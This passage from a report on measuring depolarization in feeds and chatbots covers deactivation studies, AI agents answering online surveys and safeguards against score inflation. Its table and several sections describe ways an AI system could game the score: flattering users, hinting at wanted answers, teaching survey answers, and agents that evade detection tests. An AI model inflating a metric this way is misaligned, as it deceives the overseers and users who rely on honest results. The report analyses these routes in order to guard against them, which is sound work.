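In the first large deactivation experiment, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*) paid a random group of Americans to stay off Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Their knowledge of the news fell by 0.19 standard deviations, and they paid less attention to politics. An overall index of polarization fell by 0.16 standard deviations, but dislike of the other party did not change significantly. The significant changes were in policy opinions and in how much polarizing news people saw, which naturally drops when someone gives up Facebook.

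The 2020 experiment was much larger, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid 27 percent of them to stay away for six weeks and the rest for one week, to keep the two groups' experiences similar. Leaving Facebook reduced an index of political participation by 0.17 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram reduced it by 0.09, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online. Turnout did not change. The Facebook group also knew less about recent news. Affective polarization fell by 0.03 standard deviations on both platforms, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and this time policy opinions did not change either.

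*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* found essentially no effect on attitudes between groups in France, whether the groups were parties, ideological camps, or people with and without an immigrant background. *Testing the casual impact of social media reduction around the globe* describes a planned experiment that will measure these attitudes in many more countries. The evidence so far suggests that a few weeks of disengagement do little to reduce hostility, but nobody has tested whether years of it might do more.

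Still, the 0.03 fall from deactivating Facebook is about as large as the 0.027 fall from re-ranking feeds. The two indexes contain different questions, and the deactivation result could easily be due to chance, but a builder who looked only at this score could not tell a better feed from no feed. News knowledge helps to distinguish them, because it fell when people left Facebook but did not change significantly when Stray and colleagues re-ranked feeds.

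### Answers that no person gave

AI can also replace the people who answer the survey. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that researchers should distinguish between people who get help from a chatbot, agents that fill in a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that operate inside a survey company's panel without human involvement. Getting help from a chatbot may be quite common. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45 percent of participants copied or pasted, or tried to, on a page with an open question.

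Researchers disagree about how many online survey responses come from AI agents. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and kept the five that humans rarely failed and AI agents often did. Of the 211 people, 2.4 percent failed at least one of the five. Online, the share who failed at least one ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent on MTurk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study that flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and 16 percent of responses from MTurk. MTurk had the highest rate in both studies. Prolific paid for the second study and has not released its detection tool to outsiders. Zhang and colleagues had only about 75 to 205 responses per platform, and people who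 paste in text can fail their tests.

Suspected AI answers can change a survey's result. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people interviewed in person. Without the suspected AI answers, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person result.

Nobody has measured how AI agents affect a thermometer average, but if people rate the out-party at 20 and agents rate it at 45, the average rises to 25 once agents make up a fifth of the sample. That five-point rise is nearly as large as the effect of a typical depolarization treatment. In a randomized experiment, agents would probably end up in both groups and mostly dilute the measured effect. They are a bigger problem for a platform that tracks its average over time, because their share of the sample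 may grow.

Someone could also deliberately use AI agents to fake survey responses and improve a score. Zhang and colleagues' tests never detected an agent built with full knowledge of them. The agent cost $6.23 per survey to run and earned $1, so a fraudster would lose money, but a company or political group that wanted a better score might accept the loss. A thousand fake responses would cost about $5,200 after subtracting the survey payments, provided the agents could get into the panel.

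A developer who surveys simulated people could get a better score without deceiving anyone. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes earlier research in which models' answers matched the views of American demographic groups poorly, and only modestly better when researchers told the models which group to imitate. Simulated answers can also be too similar to one another, according to *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence*. This alone can make an effect look larger. A 2-point rise is a *d* of 0.08, negligible by convention, if ratings have a standard deviation of 25. If the simulated ratings have a standard deviation of only 10, the same rise is a *d* of 0.2, which counts as small.

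### What it costs to fake behavior

Behavioral measures are harder to inflate because people have to do something, but many of these tests require very little. In the megastudy's money game, an even split would have cost the average participant only another 7.4 cents. A chatbot could probably get some users to pay that by hinting that generous people split evenly. Mummolo and Peterson report that de Quidt and colleagues found only modest demand effects in such games, so the games are somewhat protected. But a system trained to raise giving might push much harder than those researchers did.

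The bigger weakness is that each test covers one narrow act. A system could teach its users to split money evenly with opponents without changing anything else they do. The friendly British video, which wasn't designed to inflate a score, made people less likely to leave an opponent with nothing but not clearly more willing to trust one. A platform could raise its count of replies to opponents by adding a button that posts "Good point", and a chatbot could persuade users to meet a real opponent by promising an easy conversation.

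It would be much harder to fake how people treat job applicants or relatives from the other party. The situations vary, people are often tempted to treat opponents badly, and the AI system usually isn't there to prompt them. To raise such a measure across many situations, a system would probably have to change how people treat their opponents. But these measures are slow and expensive to collect.

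The table lists the easiest way to improve the score on each measure. "Demonstrated" means that researchers have seen the method change a score, though no AI system was trained to find it.

| Measure | Cheapest route | Demonstrated or predicted? | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer gap | Cool people toward their own party | Demonstrated | Report the two ratings separately |
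| Out-party rating | Ask right after a pleasant exchange | Demonstrated | Ask again a week later in a survey that looks unrelated |
| Out-party rating collected by a chatbot | Hint at the wanted answer | Predicted; ordinary surveys show little sign of it | Openly request high ratings from some users and see how far they move |
| Perceived gap between parties | Make opponents seem milder than they are | Demonstrated, though nobody checked what real opponents thought | Compare the chatbot's claims with opponents' own answers |
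| Accuracy about opponents | Teach the answers to the survey | Demonstrated on six questions | Ask about issues the conversation didn't cover |
| Felt understanding | Flatter and agree | Demonstrated for trust in a chatbot, predicted for opponents | Have real opponents state the user's views |
| Content scores | Polish the tone | Predicted as a deliberate tactic; content has improved without a change in attitudes | Survey the people who write and read the posts |
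| Approval from both sides | Commit to nothing | Predicted; the Habermas Machine's statements count against it | Ask each side what the statement would change |
| Gap in policy opinions | Get people to stop following politics | Demonstrated in 2018, but not in 2020 | Measure news knowledge and participation |
| Any average of current users | Drive hostile users away | Demonstrated only in a simulation | Follow everyone who was there at the start |
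| Any online survey | Let AI agents or simulated people answer | Demonstrated for a question about AI use, predicted for hostility | Interview a random subsample in person |
| Money games and other single acts | Teach the tested act | Predicted | Test a different act without warning |

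## How can a depolarization target be made harder to inflate?

Developers can make a depolarization score harder to inflate by keeping the system separate from the measurement. They can have someone else ask the questions, at times and on subjects the system can't predict, and never train the system on the answers. Each safeguard has a drawback, usually that it requires a larger sample, slows the decision or reduces the gain.

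### Later surveys by someone else

A delayed survey won't pick up a good mood that passes within days, but the developer shouldn't run it. It's safer to give an independent survey organization a list of everyone who was using the product when the test began, including people who have since left. The organization picks a random date for each person, say two to eight weeks later, and sends a general survey that doesn't mention the product. It reports only the average for each group, so the developer can't link individual answers to conversations or feeds and train on them.

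The main difficulty is getting people to answer surveys. Partnership on AI warns that too many surveys make people less willing to respond, and that some types of people respond more than others. It suggests paying a panel of users to answer frequently, which would help. But it also suggests using those answers for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error what gets people to answer more favorably. A system trained that way could easily learn to inflate the score.

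### Permanent control groups

To separate its own effect from that of an election, a platform needs a control group that never gets the new system. Comparing this year's survey average with last year's can't separate the two. Facebook has kept such a group for advertising since 2013. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) explains that Facebook uses each new user's ID number to randomly assign 0.5 percent of users to a group that sees no ads in the main feed for as long as they use Facebook. When Twitter introduced personalized ranking in 2016, it similarly left 1 percent of users with a chronological feed.

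The control group's ranking would ignore the depolarization score. The platform would have to maintain an old system for these users, who would miss out on the new one if it is better.

*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) describes two flaws in Twitter's control group. Its members still saw posts shared by people with personalized feeds, so the two groups became more alike and the measured effects probably shrank. Twitter also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, which made the comparison part of what the company was optimizing. In Facebook's case, the two groups responded to surveys at different rates. Among people who saw a survey invitation, 3.1 percent of those without ads completed the survey, compared with 2.4 percent of those with ads. If the extra respondents were friendlier than average, a gap like that could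 make a small effect appear where there is none.

### Held-out measures and real stakes

A developer can keep a measure held out by having outsiders write a large pool of questions and tests, then drawing a few at random for each check. A chatbot that raised warmth toward opponents by flattering its users would probably do badly on a test of whether those users trust an opponent with money.

Each check teaches a team something about the measure, and a team that makes repeated attempts can pass by luck. Suppose a team submits 20 designs, none of which has any effect, and each has a 2.5 percent chance of passing. The probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 percent. Whoever runs the checks should therefore limit the number of attempts and retire questions after a few uses.

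Behavior with real money at stake is harder to fake, and measuring it doesn't have to be expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered Facebook users between $5 and $100 to give up the site for a month, and told them that only a few, chosen at random, would actually get the offer. More than 53,000 people answered. The researchers emailed 381 of those who had said yes and paid 113, so the payments totaled at most $11,300. A platform could use the same method to offer people money for a ten-minute conversation with a supporter of the other party. If a new feed had really reduced hostility, its users should accept smaller sums.

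However, fewer than half of the 381 people took the offer when it arrived. Some of the emails may have gone to spam, but saying "yes" when there is only a small chance of real consequences is still different from following through.

### Separate ratings and several outcomes at once

Reporting in-party and out-party warmth separately shows when a system has narrowed the gap by making people dislike their own side. This requires no extra questions but may require more respondents, because a combined score can show a significant change when neither rating does, as happened in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

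A developer can also require several outcomes to improve together. In the megastudy by Voelkel and colleagues, at most five of the 25 treatments could have passed a rule requiring hostility, support for undemocratic practices and support for violence all to fall. The "exhausted majority" article would have failed it. Averaging the outcomes wouldn't work as well, because a 10-point gain on one outcome and 2-point losses on two others still average to a 2-point gain.

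A rule that requires every outcome to improve rejects many good designs. If a design improves four outcomes and the experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting each improvement, the chance of detecting all four is only 0.8⁴, or 41 percent (assuming the errors are independent). A more practical rule requires one outcome to improve and the others not to worsen by more than a margin fixed in advance.

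### Optimizing less, or not at all

Gao and colleagues found that optimizing a language model against a proxy first raised the true score and then lowered it. A developer can look for the turning point by increasing the weight on the depolarization score in small steps and running a delayed follow-up survey after each one. If the score keeps rising but the survey results stop improving, the developer should go back a step. Each step takes weeks, and the method may give up some real gains.

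Alternatively, the developer can leave the score out of training and use it only to approve or reject finished designs. Training gives a system feedback on millions of outputs, from which it can learn in detail what raises the score, whereas a monthly approval decision gives only twelve yes-or-no answers a year. The developer's staff can still learn what tends to pass, especially if their bonuses depend on it, but they learn much more slowly and would have to inflate the score on purpose.

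### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

Most of these safeguards require waiting. Economists have a method for shortening the wait, the surrogate index, which Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) set out in *The Surrogate Index*. It combines several short-term measures into a prediction of a long-term outcome:

index = expected late outcome, given a person's early measures and background

Researchers estimate the index from people they have followed for a long time. They then run an experiment, collect only the early measures, and compare the average index in the treatment and control groups.

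Suppose that in a panel of voters, each extra point of warmth toward opponents predicts 0.1 more points on a scale of fair treatment six months later, and each extra point of willingness to talk to them predicts 0.3 more. A chatbot that raises warmth by 4 points and willingness by 2 then has a predicted effect of (4 × 0.1) + (2 × 0.3) = 1.0 points on the fair treatment scale.

This prediction is correct only under three assumptions. The treatment must be assigned at random, or be as good as random once researchers adjust for people's backgrounds. The treatment's whole effect on the late outcome must pass through the early measures, which is the condition Prentice proposed for surrogates in medicine. And the early measures must predict the late outcome in the same way in the panel and in the experiment. The second assumption is a particular problem because the data can't test it. In the usual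 setup, nobody in the data has both a known treatment and a known late outcome.

Athey and colleagues applied the method to a job-training program in California, and an index based on the first six quarters came close to the program's measured effect on employment over nine years. They propose building a library of indices that have worked for particular kinds of program.

Optimization can break the second and third assumptions. A chatbot trained on the index in the example might learn to raise warmth by 20 points through flattery while leaving willingness to talk unchanged. Its predicted effect on fair treatment would be 2.0 points, twice that of the first chatbot, even if the flattery had no actual effect. This error is possible because the weights came from people who differed in warmth for ordinary reasons, such as having friends in the other party.

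An index's weights can be wrong even before anyone optimizes for the index. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that hidden causes of both the early and late outcomes can make an index overestimate long-term effects. A trusting temperament could be one such cause.

Such failures can also be hard to notice. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) tested a surrogate index on an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers whose purchases were already known. The index was off by 25 percent, and its 95 percent intervals contained the true effect only 7 percent of the time. A diagnostic test flagged the problem in 11 percent of the trials.

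Chen recommends using the index only as a secondary check. The main estimate should come from a method that measures the late outcome for a random subset of people and uses predictions only to sharpen the result:

estimate = late effect in the subset + *λ* × (predicted effect for everyone − predicted effect in the subset)

Here *λ* sets how much the predictions count. Suppose a late survey of 4,000 out of 20,000 users finds an average gain of 0.5 points, while the model predicts an average of 2.0 points for all users and 2.2 for those 4,000. With *λ* = 0.5, the estimate is 0.5 + 0.5 × (2.0 − 2.2) = 0.4 points. The inflation in the predictions has little effect because it appears in both predicted averages and mostly cancels. The gain in precision is often modest, and the guarantee depends on the subset being random, which it won't be if hostile people ignore the survey.

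### What technology companies have learned about proxies

Technology companies have the same problem with commercial goals, such as whether a user will still be active in six months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Participants largely agreed that short-term and long-term effects usually go in the same direction, and that it is often hard to find a better proxy than an early measurement of the outcome itself.

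Some of the best evidence on whether early results predict later ones comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with results after 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 percent of the time, but most changes had no significant effect, which makes agreement easy. Of the changes that would have been approved based on the early data, 79 percent also passed at 63 days. Those made up 65 percent of all the changes that passed at 63 days. The first 14 days were also part of the 63-day average, so some of the agreement was automatic.

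Depolarization is probably a harder case, because early feeling-thermometer readings greatly overstate lasting effects. The workshop's participants also said that the effects of changing content quality are more likely to reverse. Facebook once removed some of its quality controls, including those on clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

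Companies choose proxies by checking which ones tracked the long-term outcome in past experiments. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, did this with 307 tests of a recommendation system. They score a proxy as follows:

quality = *r* / √(1 + noise / signal)

Here *r* is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome. The noise is the variance of the measurement error in the new experiment, and the signal is how much the true effects on the proxy vary between experiments. Suppose a content score has an *r* of 0.4 and a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.1, while a delayed thermometer has an *r* of 0.8 and a ratio of 8. The content score is the better proxy, with a quality of 0.38 against 0.27. Ten times as many participants would cut the noise to a tenth and make the thermometer the better proxy, with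 a quality of 0.60 against 0.40. A developer with few respondents may therefore have good statistical reasons to choose a proxy that is less closely tied to hostility.

This approach assumes that new experiments resemble old ones. One workshop participant described how "metric gaming" breaks that assumption. If activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60, a team could raise the day-7 figure by sending notifications every seven days, but there would be no reason to expect the same benefit on day 60. Teams also tend to stop experiments early when effects are very large, so there is little long-term data on the extreme results that an optimizing system might produce.

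A proxy can also look better in past experiments than it is, because chance differences between the groups affect both the proxy and the outcome. Sigerson and colleagues recommend randomly splitting each experiment's participants into two parts and measuring the proxy in one and the outcome in the other. Applying this to the megastudy would show how much of the 0.83 correlation between effects on warmth and effects on giving comes from chance differences.

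An index can remain useful under limited optimization. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a company that used an index to decide which customers to target. The index's estimates were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months, while targeting customers by short-term revenue alone did not detectably beat the existing policy. This result may not carry over to a chatbot, which can invent new things to say, because the company was only choosing whom to target.

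### A monthly release decision

Suppose a platform decides every month whether to release a new version of its feed or chatbot. It surveys users of the new version and a control group, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. Chou (2026), who works at Netflix, gives the standard formula for the size of each group in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*. For an effect of *d* standard deviations, it becomes

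*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

| Effect (standard deviations) | Thermometer points, if the standard deviation is 25 | Respondents per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 1.25 | 6,270 |
| 0.03 | 0.75 | 17,420 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 156,800 |

An effect of 0.03 is realistic for a feed. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found an effect of 0.027. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which collects the experience of several platforms, reports that ranking changes typically move broad attitudes by less than 0.05 after one to six months.

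The platform would therefore need about 34,800 completed surveys for each decision. At $5 each, that is $174,000 a month, which a large platform can afford. Finding enough willing people may be harder. Facebook sent 9.6 million invitations to get its 53,000 answers. At that rate, 34,800 answers would take 6.3 million invitations a month, although a simpler survey might get a higher response rate. A chatbot company with 50,000 users would need 70 percent of them to answer.

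Surveying people before the test as well as after it would cut the required sample by about half, to 8,900 per group, if the two answers correlate at 0.7. Using a small sample without the earlier survey would be a mistake. With 2,000 people per group, an estimate has to exceed 0.062 to be significant, so every version that passed would appear at least twice as effective as one with a true effect of 0.03.

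Chou proposes combining the proxy with the outcome it stands for, and giving the outcome more weight in larger experiments. A platform with 2,000 respondents would then rely mostly on faster proxies, while one with 200,000 could rely mostly on the late survey that measures the outcome.

These numbers make the late survey a reasonable basis for a monthly decision but a poor training signal. Someone guessing from one person's rating which version that person had used would be right 50.6 percent of the time. Measuring a single post's effect is even harder. If a user sees 100 posts a day for a month and each contributes equally to an effect of 0.03, detecting one post's contribution would take about 157 billion people per group.

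In practice, a platform would train a model to predict survey answers from features that many posts share, and then optimize the feed for those predictions. This would also optimize for the model's errors. One platform reported that its predictions of users' answers about individual posts typically correlated with the real answers at only about 0.2. Hostility toward a party would be harder to predict, because it is much harder to trace to a single post than whether someone liked that post. A developer would do better to train on a measure that is available sooner, such as a content score, and use the later survey to decide whether to release the result.

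### Should anyone have such a target?

Some critics object to the target itself, however well a developer measures it. The communication scholars Daniel Kreiss and Shannon McGregor argue that research on polarization pays too little attention to inequality, and that polarization can result from a group's demand for equal rights. Thermometer scores don't reflect this. If one party wants to take the vote away from a minority, the score improves as much when members of the minority become 20 points warmer toward that party as when the party's supporters become 20 points warmer toward the minority.

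Bridging has a similar problem, because it ranks a post highly only if both sides approve of it. If it had been used in the American South in 1960, it would have ranked few posts by civil-rights protesters highly.

Clyde (2022) worries in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It* that over-optimizing a bridging score would silence some views altogether, and asks whether climate advocates would have to soften bad news. He also argues that people leave a citizens' assembly with an opinion they have thought through and can endorse, whereas users of a bridging feed never take part in the deliberation and may not know why they see what they see.

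Volunteers in an experiment consent to having their feeds changed, but most platform users would never get the chance. Telling users the purpose could also weaken the measurement, since people who know that a chatbot is supposed to make them like the other party may answer accordingly, or resist. A platform could ask for general consent in advance and explain the details afterwards. It could also make the feed optional, as Bluesky does with MySky, but Partnership on AI reports that only 1 or 2 percent of users adjust the controls they are given, so someone still has to choose the default for everyone else.

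Stray and colleagues reply that they want constructive conflict, not consensus. They also point out that existing feeds aren't neutral. Posts that are sensational, moralizing or hostile to the other side get more engagement, so a feed that maximizes engagement tends to promote them, whether or not anyone measures the effect on users.

The second point is a good argument for measuring polarization but a weaker one for optimizing it. There is good evidence that hostile posts attract engagement, but less evidence that engagement-based ranking makes people more hostile. When researchers switched users of Facebook, Instagram and X between algorithmic and chronological feeds, affective polarization did not detectably change. Given that uncertainty, a platform could monitor hostility and reject designs that increase it, without training any system to make users like each other.

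The first point depends on whether the platform can distinguish constructive conflict from suppressed conflict, which a feeling thermometer doesn't measure. The monthly comparison could provide some evidence by also tracking how often people sign petitions or join protests, and how many people see posts by minority groups. If a new feed raised warmth but reduced any of these, the platform would have good reason not to release it.
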